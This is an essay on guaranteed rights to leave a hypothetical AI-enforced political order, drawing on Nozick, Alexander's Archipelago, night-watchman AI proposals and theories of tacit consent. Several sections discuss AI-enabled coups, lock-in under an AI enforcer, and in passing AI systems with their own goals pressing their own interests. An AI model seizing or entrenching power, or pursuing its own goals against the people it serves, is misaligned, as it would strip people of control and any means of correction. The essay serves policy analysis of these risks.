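# Guaranteed rights to leave an AI-enforced political order

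## What an exit guarantee is and why AI raises the question

An exit guarantee is a binding promise that people may leave a political order and take a stated share of its resources with them. Rights to emigrate are centuries old, but the exit guarantee is a recent idea meant for an AI-enforced order. In this kind of state, which does not exist yet, AI systems hold more force than anyone living under them and do most of the enforcement. The enforcer is whoever commands that force, which could be a ruler, a coalition of governments or the AI itself. Leavers are the people who take up the promise, and a departing community is a group that leaves together and then governs itself. Exit guarantees have been proposed, but no state, company or treaty body has issued one.

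Suppose that one coalition controls all the force on Earth through its AI systems. It keeps the peace, nobody goes hungry, and most people put up with its rules. But a religious community of ten thousand people objects to the requirement that every child have an AI tutor, which offends their faith. They cannot defeat the coalition or outvote everyone else, and emigrating would not help because the coalition's rules apply in every country. They can only argue or obey unless they have an exit guarantee, which would let them give notice, collect what they are due, and set up under their own rules on an island or in an orbital habitat.

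The case shows why the definition of an exit guarantee should include a share of resources. Permission to leave has some value on its own when there are other countries to go to. But if the enforcer holds all the land and every power station, people who leave will have nowhere to go unless it gives them some of what it holds.

### What subjects lose when rulers stop needing them

Rulers have usually been stronger than any one subject, but none could rule alone, and this dependence gave subjects what protection they had. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over their institutions without any AI rebelling, describes the dependence in detail. States have needed their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper treats that need as a key reason states became more responsive. A government that wants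 skilled workers pays for schools, and one that wants a motivated mass army has a reason to extend political rights. Dictators also need people, at least to staff the secret police.

Soldiers are the clearest case. A government that badly mistreats the population its army comes from risks a coup, or an army that stands aside while somebody else takes over. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. *Liberty by Design*, which examines the automation of institutions, says most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even if ordered to. That probably overstates their restraint, since soldiers have often fired on crowds, but a commander could seldom be sure in advance that they would obey. An automated army removes that doubt. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the systems that AI companies use internally, points out that traditional coups needed many conspirators, whereas a small group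 with highly advanced AI might need hardly any. *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people best placed to attempt a coup, including in established democracies.

Human officials have had a quieter kind of power because they can interpret rules, delay, resign and talk to journalists. An AI official under firm control does none of this, which is part of its appeal to a government that wants predictable administration. Outsiders may not notice the change. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid AI suppliers to retain any data, which makes it hard for suppliers to monitor what their customers do, and that legislatures often lack the access or capacity to do so.

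Workers matter to rulers mainly as taxpayers, and there is some historical evidence of what happens when rulers no longer need their taxes. Political scientists call a government that lives on oil revenue or similar outside income a "rentier state". *Gradual Disempowerment* cites such states as examples of governments that grew more independent of their citizens, since people who pay no tax take less part in politics and the ruler can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. If AI systems came to produce most of the economy's output, any government could end up in this position. Paying everyone an income from the proceeds would not restore the old balance, because citizens would then depend on the state for their living, which would give the state leverage over them.

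Open revolt has been people's last resort against a state. A state with good enough surveillance and prediction might break up a protest movement before it gained strength, and could use autonomous weapons against any movement it failed to predict.

*Liberty by Design* argues that companies, governments and armies all need human labour, so an institution that its people abandon will fail. This made leaving a form of pressure. East Germany closed the border in Berlin in 1961 in large part because so many of its skilled workers were going west. An enforcer that ran on AI would have no such reason to build a wall, since it would not need the people who left as soldiers or engineers. It would also have no reason to treat them better so that they stayed. It would lose only what they took with them, and under an exit guarantee it has agreed to accept that loss.

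The rentier states support the part of this argument about taxes, but they still need human soldiers and clerks, and some of them have fallen to uprisings and coups. No state has yet replaced its soldiers, officials and workers all together, so the claim about what would follow is a forecast based on a plausible mechanism. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that even democratic countries could well turn autocratic once nobody needs human labour for production or war.

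### Lock-in

Losing leverage would matter less if bad governments still ended on their own, as they mostly did in the past when tyrants died, their heirs quarrelled or neighbours invaded. The fear is that these things would stop happening under an AI-enforced order. The result is usually called lock-in, a state in which a set of rulers, rules or values becomes close to impossible to change for a very long time.

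*What is lock-in?* collects several definitions of the term. Stafforini and Vandermerwe count any property of the world, good or bad, as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel defines lock-in more narrowly, as a world with a single AI decision-maker at the top whose values never change. That is more or less the situation of the ten thousand.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes some ways an AI-enforced political order could arise. An authoritarian government could use AI to search vast amounts of data for dissenters. People might use advanced AI to make commitments that bind them indefinitely. A world government, with no rival state to compete against, might keep its constitution for an extremely long time. All this assumes that AI systems can keep a set of rules stable over such periods, which is an unsettled technical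 question.

Power can be concentrated without being locked in, and some writers think people infer the second from the first too quickly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. This is a fair demand, and the loss of leverage partly meets it by explaining why strikes, mutinies and uprisings might stop working. It gives much less reason to expect the failure of courts, elections and rival states, which could survive if several parties held powerful AI and watched one another. An exit guarantee is best understood as insurance in case they do not survive.

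An exit guarantee has to last about as long as the order it protects people from, which makes it a small piece of deliberate lock-in. That is in tension with Forethought's recommendation that major new laws and institutions lapse unless someone renews them, perhaps after 20 years, because lasting commitments are dangerous when nobody yet knows what the right rules are. Forethought also quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. But an exit guarantee with an expiry date would be of little use to a child born the year before it ran out. The defence of a lasting guarantee is that it fixes very little, only that a way out stays open, though a permanent rule about who owns what share of the world's resources is a substantial commitment.

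By late 2026, people were debating these questions in public as well as among specialists. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reported that many people in San Francisco's AI industry regard "handover", in which humanity cedes the direction of its future to a benevolent AI, as one of the better outcomes available. She could not see what part the consent of most of humanity played in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, answered that he knew of no alternative that was both stable and less bad, apart from not building superintelligent AI (AI that outdoes people at practically everything) at all. He added that most AI companies and their leaders know how unwelcome handover is. If he is right about the alternatives and someone builds superintelligence anyway, a great many people may live under an order they never agreed to, and what that order owes to those who do not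 want to live under it becomes a practical question.

### Leaving, seceding and being admitted

A right to leave differs from a right to secede, though the two are easily confused. When a region secedes, the border moves around everyone who lives there. If the ten thousand share their valley with three thousand neighbours who are content with the coalition, secession would put those neighbours under a government they did not choose. Leavers move themselves, and the border stays where it is unless their share includes land, in which case leaving begins to resemble secession. A workable test for telling them apart is whether anyone who did not choose to leave ends up under the departing community's rule.

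A right to leave one place does not include a right to enter another. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 says that everyone may leave any country, including their own, but it contains no general right to enter a country of which one is not a citizen. Many would-be emigrants have been stopped because other countries refused to admit them. Under a single worldwide enforcer, there would be no other country to admit those who leave, so the guarantee would have to provide a destination as well as a right to depart. If several AI-enforced orders existed side by side, permission to leave one might be worth little without permission to enter another.

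An exit guarantee also differs from competition among governments for residents. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout described how people might choose among towns by picking the mix of taxes and services they preferred. Later writers have built on his idea, hoping that people's ability to move will discipline governments. That depends on governments wanting residents, and they have wanted them largely for their taxes and work. If AI replaced that work, it would weaken the competition too. Under a guarantee, people who leave are entitled to their share even if no government wants them.

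### The five parts of a guarantee

Anyone drafting an exit guarantee has to settle five things, because leaving even one open can cause the guarantee to fail.

1. Who may leave. The drafter must decide whether one person can go or only a group, and of what size. Some of the ten thousand are children, and others may be adults whose families have decided for them. People not yet born may want to leave one day, and so may AI systems, if any of them turn out to have interests of their own.

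2. With what share. Ten thousand people are about one in 830,000 of those now alive. An equal share of the Earth's land would give them some 180 square kilometres, a little more than Liechtenstein. But the Sun puts out roughly a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight, and an equal share of *that* would come to about 1,200 times all the sunlight falling on the planet. So a great deal hangs on which resources the drafter counts. It also matters whether shares are equal at all. AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a scenario and set of recommendations for managing superintelligence, drew an objection on this point: *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* complains that in its imagined future the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI turns into permanent property rights over resources in space. If the same principle governed exit, a community of poor people would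 be free to leave with next to nothing.

3. By what procedure and at what charge. Leavers need to know whom to notify, who checks that they are acting freely, and how long the process takes. An exit charge is any tax, forfeiture, fee or delay that falls on people because they leave. Delay belongs on the list, since the ten thousand go on living under the tutoring rule for as long as their application is pending.

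4. Under which standing conditions, meaning rules that go on binding leavers after they have gone. An enforcer will hardly let a departing community build weapons that threaten everyone else. Other limits are harder to judge. Forethought asks whether people who own resources in space may use them to create beings that suffer terribly, and admits to having no good answer.

5. Backed by what. The promise might rest on a court, on a rival power that would punish a breach, on rules built into the enforcing AI, or on nothing except the enforcer's word.

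The parts of the guarantee also have to work together. A generous share becomes a small one if a tax takes nine-tenths of it, and a departing community with plenty of land could be unable to defend it if it is banned from owning advanced AI.

### The main doubt

Most doubts about the idea concern the fifth part. A power strong enough to guarantee that people can leave is also strong enough to stop them. Dickens (2026) writes in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* that civil liberties will outlast the arrival of superintelligence only if those who control the superintelligence allow it. A right to leave is also a civil liberty, and a burdensome one for the party that has to honour it.

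The same difficulty came up in the discussion of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, which proposes a superhuman AI limited to keeping the peace. One commenter remarked that states today bargain knowing that war is possible. If war is banned, much depends on what each side can fall back on when talks fail. An exit guarantee is one possible fallback, but unlike war, it is available to the weaker side only if the stronger side cooperates.

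One response is to prevent such a lopsided situation from arising. Dickens suggests giving everyone a personal AI, improving the technology in steps small enough that no new generation could defeat all the older ones combined, and distributing each new version before starting on the next. A developer that kept the latest model to itself then couldn't defeat everyone else. He gives this plan perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of getting round the problem that somebody must first build superintelligence and then choose to share it, and he thinks it would need a binding international agreement anyway. *AI 2040* also proposes spreading power across many companies and several countries, because even if developers learn to make AI do what they intend, a tiny group might otherwise control "the world's only army of superintelligences".

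If one party does come to dominate, the best time to get a promise from it is beforehand, while others can still refuse to cooperate. In a related argument about the United States and China, Forethought says that superintelligence would create so much wealth that a country should prefer a certain 80 per cent of it to an 80 per cent chance of everything and a 20 per cent chance of nothing, so promising to share is in the leader's own interest. An exit share for dissenters would be a far smaller concession than the 20 per cent in that example. But this reasoning holds only while the race is undecided. A winner already has everything, so it will keep its promise only if it wants to or if something it cannot undo compels it.

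## Existing designs for an order that people can leave

Nobody has drafted a full exit guarantee. The closest models are political orders made up of many communities, with a strong protector above them that keeps the peace. Robert Nozick and Scott Alexander made the protector a government, while Eric Neyman and Forethought made it superhuman AI. In all of these designs, the protector stays in charge wherever people go, so they are better guides to leaving a community than to leaving an enforcer. This makes them less useful for the ten thousand, who object to a rule that the enforcer itself made.

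### Nozick's framework for utopia

The American philosopher Robert Nozick published the oldest of these designs in 1974 as *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He starts from a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them. The inhabitants have the same power, so those who dislike their world can imagine a better one and move there. Most worlds would soon empty, because a world lasts only if its members cannot imagine another lasting world where they would rather live.

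Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, applies the idea to real associations, such as villages and communes. An association is stable if none of its members would rather belong to another one that they believe would be stable. A member's wish for a commune where the others do all the chores therefore doesn't make an association unstable, provided the member realizes that the others would leave such a commune.

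Nozick then works out what each person would receive. An association will admit a newcomer only if its members gain at least as much from her presence as they give up to get her. If several associations want her, they will bid against one another until she receives all that her presence is worth to them, which economists call her marginal contribution. If a doctor is worth 100 to each of several villages, for example, a village that offers 60 will lose her to one that offers 70, and the bidding will stop near 100. An association can follow some other rule, such as equal shares, only if all its members accept it, because anyone who disagrees will go elsewhere.

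Like Tiebout's competition among towns, this protects people only while others want what they bring. If AI doctors are better and nearly free, the same woman may be worth only 5 to any village, for her company, so none will offer her more. Nozick points out that membership can benefit a person far more than it burdens the others, so she would probably find a home somewhere, but she could not bargain for land or energy.

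Nozick's real-world version of the thought experiment, which he calls the framework, is a wide range of communities that people may found, join if the members admit them, and leave. He thinks no single community could suit everyone. Even if one could, he argues, the way to find it would be to let people try many and abandon the ones they disliked. A community may make its internal rules as strict as it likes. A minimal or "night-watchman" state stands above the communities, protects people against violence and theft, enforces contracts and does little else. Somebody also has to settle disputes between communities and secure people's freedom to move, since some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

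Nozick argues that a commune may tell a member to share equally or leave, but a nation should let its citizens opt out of such a requirement and stay. Unlike citizens of a nation, members of a small community cannot avoid running into a person who refuses to conform, and they may own their land jointly. By this reasoning, the ten thousand should be able to refuse the AI tutors and stay where they are, and an exit guarantee is their second-best remedy, for when the enforcer will not grant exemptions.

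Nozick's framework lets any member of any community leave, but it is much less clear about the share they may take with them. He suggests that people who join a community could write into their contract that it must compensate them if it later changes its character, and they could use the money to leave. That would not help people born under a coalition, who never signed a contract. Towards the end of the chapter, he asks what a leaver may take along and whether someone may leave to escape punishment, but he says only that the principles will be complicated. On procedure, he rejects compulsory waiting periods and information programmes for people who want to start or join a new community. The main standing condition is that no community may force its way of life on another.

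The minimal state provides the backing, and the critics have a point about this. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* includes the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's objection that a state has interests of its own and would spoil the framework it was supposed to protect. Bader notes that people can choose their association but not the framework, which imposes its ideals on anyone who would have preferred a different one.

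### Archipelago

Scott Alexander's blog post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) describes a similar order in more practical detail. In it, a wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a free galleon to any group of like-minded people large enough to support itself. Conservative Christians start one community, free-marketeers another, and dieters a third where nobody may leave doughnuts lying about. Each community has a charter and whatever government it likes, including absolute monarchy.

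A central body called UniGov does what the islands cannot do for themselves. Its army, which every community helps fund, stops invasions and pollution that harms other islands. UniGov lets each community decide how much outside media it receives. Its most important job is to enforce the right to leave. Someone who wants to leave can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy and fly out the next day. If her community uses the slightest coercion to keep her, UniGov destroys its city. UniGov also sets rules on child-rearing and teaches every child how to leave.

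Alexander finds taxes harder to handle. Parents might move to an island with high taxes and excellent schools, then leave once their children had grown up. He imagines that UniGov would make such people pay a higher tax to the island they left. But a lesbian who fled a community that oppressed her should not have to fund it, so perhaps the money should go to UniGov. Either way, this is a charge for leaving in a design that otherwise makes leaving free, and Alexander does not explain who would decide which departures deserved it.

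In Scott Alexander's Archipelago, people who leave a community get their passage and a place in the capital, which admits everyone. A large enough group also gets a ship and the right to settle empty land. Leavers have no stated claim on their old community's property. These terms are generous enough while empty islands remain, but Alexander admits that the real world has no such frontier and that Archipelago does not look like a practical solution. Space could provide a frontier, unless the enforcer had already claimed all of it.

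He also hopes that easy exit would restrain oppressors, since factory owners who kept losing workers would have to treat those who stayed better. But that pressure disappears once AI does the work. The post describes no vote or court that could hold UniGov to its duties. In what Alexander calls his fantasy, the islanders are patriotic about UniGov and most pay its taxes gladly.

### Would the communities splinter?

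One objection to Archipelago, and to Nozick's framework, is that communities would split whenever a rule burdened some of their members. People tend to favour strict rules for others, but a member who faced a fine or a punishment could simply leave. After enough departures, the islands would hold little more than single households.

People's current behavior suggests that few would leave a place over mild rules. Slate Star Codex observes that Americans can move freely among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs, friends and families where they are. This is a casual observation, not a measurement. American states also differ far less than the proposed islands would, and someone facing prison has a stronger reason to move than someone who dislikes their tax bill.

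The design limits the founding of new communities, because a group must be able to support itself before it gets a ship. One angry person can move to an existing island but cannot found a new one. AI would weaken this limit. If machines could grow the food and run the clinic, a single family might qualify, and then only the wish for company would hold larger communities together. Nozick's own theory does not settle whether communities would shrink or grow, because that depends on what people gain from one another. In one of his examples, a community of *n* people produces a total benefit of *n*², so each member's equal share is *n*. Everybody then does better in a larger community, and people keep leaving small ones for bigger ones without end.

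Total splintering therefore looks unlikely, but two kinds of community would have trouble. Communities that redistribute may lose the members who put in more than they get out, unless those members believe in sharing. Communities that punish would have trouble if offenders could leave before serving their sentences. A drafter can address this by requiring people to settle debts and serve sentences before they leave, though an enforcer could abuse that rule by inventing charges against people who apply to leave.

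### Neyman's night-watchman AI

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), by Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, gives the protector's job to an AI. It imagines that the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence and agree to build a single AI peacekeeper instead. The peacekeeper would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism but leave ordinary murders to the national police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the attack would fail, and if Russia went ahead anyway, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also prevent anyone from building a rival AI that could defeat it, stop countries from extorting concessions, and guard against lock-in, including AI-enforced dictatorship.

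The major powers would first negotiate a written list of the AI's duties, perhaps with exceptions to keep every power in the agreement. Neyman regretfully suggests that China might need one for Taiwan. They would then open the training process to one another, so that each could check that the AI had learned the agreed duties and had no hidden loyalties. He compares this to the framing of the United States Constitution, when the states compromised because they all wanted a union. Once the AI was running, a panel of people or AIs could settle ambiguities in its duties, and a consensus of the major powers could amend them or retire the AI.

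Neyman's proposal protects states from one another but gives nobody a right to leave a state. Neyman wants the AI to prevent genocide, which would help people in the worst danger but not a community that objected to compulsory tutors. One commenter came closer to an exit guarantee by suggesting several night watchmen, each with its own territory, and free movement between the territories so people could choose the one that suited them.

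The proposal also closes off space, a likely destination for leavers, because Neyman wants the AI to block early claims to it. He imagines a treaty from 1700 in which England gives the other powers all of Canada in return for the whole Milky Way beyond the Earth. He thinks such a treaty should have no force today, because the signatories did not speak for later generations and did not know how much they were giving up. Leavers who signed away all future claims in exchange for an island might be making the same mistake. Neyman has not worked out how space would later open up, and until it did, leavers could go only to places on Earth that somebody already owned.

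The comment about what each side falls back on when talks fail raises a serious problem, because the fallback affects how much each side gets. Suppose two powers are dividing 100 units of wealth and split the gains from agreement equally. If war would leave one with 50 and the other with 10, agreement gains them 40, and they end up with 70 and 30. If war is banned and each falls back on present holdings of 30, they end up with 50 each, so the ban has moved 20 units from one to the other before talks begin. The commenter thought that existing property plus peace might serve as the fallback on Earth but saw no equivalent for space, which nobody owns. A power that expected to lose by the new fallback might refuse to build the AI, and negotiators might then have to settle at the start the hard questions about space that Neyman hoped to postpone. Leavers have the same interest in the fallback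 as the weaker power does, because an exit share sets the least they can end up with.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

A single peacekeeper on Earth could do little about a settlement in another galaxy. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that people in neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to learn of an attack there and respond, and that they might prefer not to intervene. The post develops a passing suggestion from AI Futures' space plan that every probe sent to settle another star should carry its own peacekeeping AI. This nightwatchman would be stronger than anything else in the colony, and would stay that way by monitoring heavy industry and any new superhuman AI. No further probe could leave the colony without a copy on board. All the copies would enforce one universal code, which protects property and forbids a few enormously harmful acts.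 Otherwise the settlers could govern themselves as they wished.

The nightwatchmen could also make contracts binding across great distances. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy each agree to spend resources on something the other values. If Andy cheated from the first day, Earl would keep his side of the agreement for two million years before the news reached him. With a nightwatchman at each end, the one near Andy could check what he was doing and make him keep the agreement.

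This is the most useful idea in the four designs for guaranteeing exit. A promise to supply a departing community with energy, or to leave its star alone, could be a contract of this kind, and the nightwatchman would enforce it where the promiser lives. This works only if the promiser does not control the nightwatchman. If the enforcer designed the nightwatchman, the leavers would still have to trust the enforcer.

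The code Forethought sketches gives people no right to leave a star system and no share to leave with. A colony could become a tyranny and stop its people from leaving, as long as it respected property and avoided the forbidden harms. Forethought also says that colonists should not be free to set off and govern themselves entirely. Yet this is the only one of the four designs in which people might one day live outside the protector's reach, because the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another.

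The paper's support for this scheme probably depends on strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It argues that no present government deserves such power, because surveillance that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. It predicts that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with exact limits, but the case for the nightwatchmen depends on that prediction.

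### The case for markets and democracy

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that people should keep using markets and democracy, suitably adapted, even in the far future. They criticise by name "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society could steer itself towards a very good future, and the "long reflection", a long period of debate before any irreversible step. Their doubts about radical new institutions also apply to exit guarantees and nightwatchmen, though they do not discuss either.

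They compare forecasts of permanent oligarchy to those of Marx, who saw real pressures on wages but did not foresee that democracies would respond with welfare states. They say earlier work on lock-in assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, separated powers and individual rights help to prevent one. They also ask why negotiators would want an AI to enforce a bargain for a very long time, when contracts and laws already let people bind themselves for as long as they choose.

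They also reject the comparison with oil states. An oil state owns its wells and needs only a few people to run them. If citizens owned the AI systems and the government depended on taxing them, the owners could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, much as workers strike now. That is a good reply as long as the government respects their ownership, but a government with an automated army could take the systems by force.

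A defender of exit guarantees can accept much of this, since the guarantee is only insurance against the failure of democratic institutions and does not compete with them. Goldstein and Salib want to put some rules beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, citing the American Bill of Rights as an example. Ten thousand voters among eight billion will never decide an election, so a right to leave with a share could be one of those rules.

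Whether democracy can outlast its citizens' leverage remains in dispute. Goldstein and Salib draw on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites who fear a revolution promise to share their wealth. The poor do not believe them, because the elites can go back on their word once the danger passes. So the elites extend the vote, which is much harder to take back. Goldstein and Salib accept that elites would lose this motive if revolution became impossible, but they answer that new weapons might be cheap enough to make citizens more dangerous, or that AI systems with goals of their own might press for redistribution. Neither possibility helps the ten thousand much, because a peacekeeping AI would have the job of keeping such weapons away from people, and AI systems that bargain for themselves have no obvious reason to bargain for anyone else. That no institution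 has yet been dominant is also weak evidence, because needing people was a large part of what held rulers back.

Leavers also have reason to want a very long commitment, because once they have gone, they will have little to bargain with when the promise comes up for renewal. *Liberalism Forever* gives a strong reason not to create a dominant enforcer to guarantee exits, but a much weaker reason not to demand a guarantee from an enforcer that will exist anyway.

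The table compares the proposals with the five parts of a guarantee. They cover the share least, and only Archipelago offers land to people who leave.

| Proposal | Who may leave | Share | Procedure and charge | Standing conditions | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | Any member of a community | Only what a contract on joining provides | Mostly blank | No force against other communities | The minimal state |
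| Archipelago | Anyone, including children | Free passage, and empty land for groups that can support themselves | Request at an embassy; extra tax for some | No war, pollution or unwanted broadcasts; rules on child-rearing; UniGov's taxes | UniGov's army |
| Neyman's night-watchman AI | Blank | Blank | Blank | No aggression, rival superhuman AI or early claims to space | An AI that the major powers inspect and can jointly amend |
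| Forethought's nightwatchmen | Blank | Blank | Every probe carries a copy; otherwise blank | The universal code, and perhaps taxes | A nightwatchman in every settled star system |
| Goldstein and Salib's liberal order | Blank | Blank | Blank | Basic rules agreed across a loose federation | Elections, separated powers and individual rights |

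## Whether staying counts as consent

An exit guarantee protects the people who leave, but it might also seem to justify the enforcer's rule over those who stay. The argument is that anyone who objected could have taken a share and left, so those who stayed have agreed to the rules. An AI-enforced order's claim to rule would then not rest on force alone, and a promise made for ten thousand dissenters would give it authority over eight billion people.

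The argument that staying counts as consent goes back to Plato's *Crito*, in which Socrates, awaiting execution, imagines the laws of Athens telling him why he should not escape. They say that any Athenian who comes of age and dislikes the city may take his property and go wherever he likes, so a man who stays has agreed to obey. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) finds this version more plausible than its modern successors because the Athenians in it at least face a choice.

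### Locke and Hume

The best-known modern version is in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke thought people are born free and that only their own consent can make them subject to a government. Since few people say they consent, he relied on tacit consent, which people give without saying anything. According to section 119, anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws for as long as they enjoy it. Owning land counts, and so does lodging for a week, travelling on the highway or simply being in the territory.

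Section 120 adds that people who join a commonwealth bring their land under its jurisdiction, and that later owners take the land on the same terms. Under section 121, an owner who has consented only tacitly may sell or give away the land, which stays under the old government, and then join another commonwealth or help found a new one in a place that nobody possesses.

Locke offers no such exit to people who have expressly agreed to become members. They remain subjects for life unless the government collapses or expels them. Under this rule, an enforcer could cancel an exit guarantee by getting everyone to swear an oath of membership, so the guarantee should state that the right to leave survives any oath.

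Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), called consent the best foundation for a government but thought that hardly any government had ever rested on it. He argued that people can consent by staying only if they believe their allegiance is a matter of choice, and most people believe they owe it from birth.

One example is a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. No law stops him from leaving, and there may be a good country across the border, but he has no means of getting there or living there. He could leave if he had savings and an interpreter. His case is an objection to the premise that anyone who is allowed to leave is able to.

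Hume's other example is a man who is carried aboard a ship while asleep and who must leap into the ocean and drown if he wants to leave. Lack of money doesn't keep him aboard. Here Hume attacks the premise that there is somewhere tolerable to go. The man's being asleep also undermines the idea that he came under the captain's authority by some act of his own. A passenger who had bought a ticket would be surrounded by the same ocean, but he would have agreed to the voyage before boarding, which people born into a state never had the chance to do.

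A guarantee that paid leavers in cash might help Hume's peasant, who is too poor to leave his country, but not his man on the ship, who was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. A worldwide AI-enforced order would have no foreigners, so nobody could consent to it in this way.

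### Simmons's conditions

Simmons works out what it takes for silence to mean agreement from an ordinary case. A chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and so everybody has consented. Simmons thinks this works because the case meets five conditions:

1. The members are awake, know what is going on, and know that the situation calls for them to consent or refuse.
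2. They have a reasonable period in which to object, and they know how to do it.
3. They know when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

Silence counts as consent only if objecting is not too hard and its consequences are not ruinous. If members at a meeting could object only by doing a back handspring, their silence would not be consent. Nor would it be consent if the chairman had objectors dismissed and imprisoned. But a member who kept quiet for fear of a minor loss, such as missing a lift to the station, would still have consented.

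Ordinary residence fails this test because nobody asks residents for their consent. Simmons thinks Locke confused consent with other reasons for obeying. People who use a state's roads and police may owe it something out of fairness or gratitude, but they have not agreed to anything. The same fairness argument could apply to an AI enforcer that kept the peace, even if it did not guarantee a right to leave.

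With an exit guarantee, people would at least face an explicit choice between staying and leaving. The philosopher Joseph Tussman held that a formal choice of this kind would turn staying into consent, even if emigrating was unpleasant. Simmons agrees that such a procedure could meet the conditions on awareness and timing, and that the state could help poor people to move. He doubts that the state could reduce the hardship of leaving enough, because most people value home, family and friends above all and cannot take them along. Losing them may be a disaster, "if only a small one".

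This objection is weaker if the ten thousand leave together, because they take most of their friends and relatives with them. It remains strong for a woman whose husband wants to stay, or for anyone attached to the valley itself.

Simmons's view is now the usual one, but it has critics. In *Consent by Residence*, Puryear (2019) describes walking into a port terminal in Barbados past a sign that said entering counted as consent to a search. He argues that he consented even though he only wanted to get into town, so consent does not require an aim of consenting. He also imagines a host who announces that guests who stay past ten agree to help pay for the cleaning. He thinks a guest who heard this and lost track of time still owes the money. In his view, people can consent without knowing it if they could reasonably be expected to know.

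These examples are persuasive largely because they involve ownership. The host may set terms because he owns the house. An enforcer that took its territory by force would first have to show that it had any right to set terms there.

Puryear also argues that people can stay voluntarily even if they could not have left, provided that, as many philosophers believe, free action does not require the ability to do otherwise. Locke gives a good example in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, in which a man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see and is glad to stay. But this argument does not help the drafter, because if contented people consent even when they cannot leave, the guarantee adds nothing to the enforcer's authority over them. Discontented people who cannot leave have not consented at all.

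Other recent defenders of tacit consent allow for people who stay but object. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that evidence can overturn. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, drops residence as a criterion and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. On either view, the ten thousand could register their objection to the tutors, stay in their valley, and not count as having agreed. Cíbik's test is weak in an AI-enforced order because people under close enough surveillance may show no dissent, whatever they think.

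### A fair share and somewhere to go

The philosopher Michael Otsuka tried to defend Locke in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), summarised in his *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian* (2006). He holds that a government has authority only over people who have actually consented to it. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepts that people can consent by staying on when they come of age. He answers Hume by proposing that everyone first have a claim to an equally advantageous share of the world's land and resources, so that those who leave have somewhere to go. Anyone who refused every government could then acquire a plot outside their jurisdiction and declare it a one-citizen sovereign state. If no ungoverned land remained, the person would have a right to secede.

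The man on the ship would then have somewhere to go if he left. The equal share also meets a second complaint, that consent is worth little when one side has much less bargaining power.

Otsuka concedes that this is not enough for everyone, because many people would find life alone on a plot, however large, far worse than life in a decent society. Their staying could bind them only if they had a wide range of societies to choose from, differing in politics, culture and size, and the means to move easily and do well in several of them. He therefore favours a loose confederation of self-governing cities, towns and regions, where people who stayed put would probably do so because the place suited them.

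This is the most promising version of the argument, but its conditions are demanding. A guarantee of exit to only one island would fall well short of them. Otsuka also accepts that people with a fair start could validly consent to very illiberal societies. If the coalition met his conditions, its tutoring rule would bind the parents who stayed, however much they hated it.

### Leaving a digital platform

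Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, examines a similar argument about technology companies in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024). He asks what gives the people who run social networks, search engines and chatbots the right to govern their users. A common answer is that users who dislike one platform can move to another or start their own, so those who remain have accepted its rules.

Lazar replies that staying confers authority only if there are reasonable alternatives. Most people would lose too much by giving up digital platforms altogether, so the alternative has to be another platform, and a choice between awful platforms gives none of them authority. The other platform must be well governed, by people with the right to govern it. The appeal to exit therefore assumes an answer to the question it was supposed to settle. It also rewards bad government, since one platform could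 neglect its users and still claim their consent because a competitor had done the work of treating people properly. A coalition could likewise point to a well-run island to claim the consent of people it neglects.

Departing communities have a partial answer that platform users mostly lack. If every adult who founds the island expressly agrees to its rules, the island's authority over them rests on that agreement. Their children, however, will not have agreed to live there, like Hume's man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep.

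Lazar also doubts that one person's consent means much when other people's choices settle the outcome. If nearly everyone stays, the coalition will dominate the planet whether or not one more family leaves. A family that stays has shown only that, since it must live with this power either way, it would rather have the benefits.

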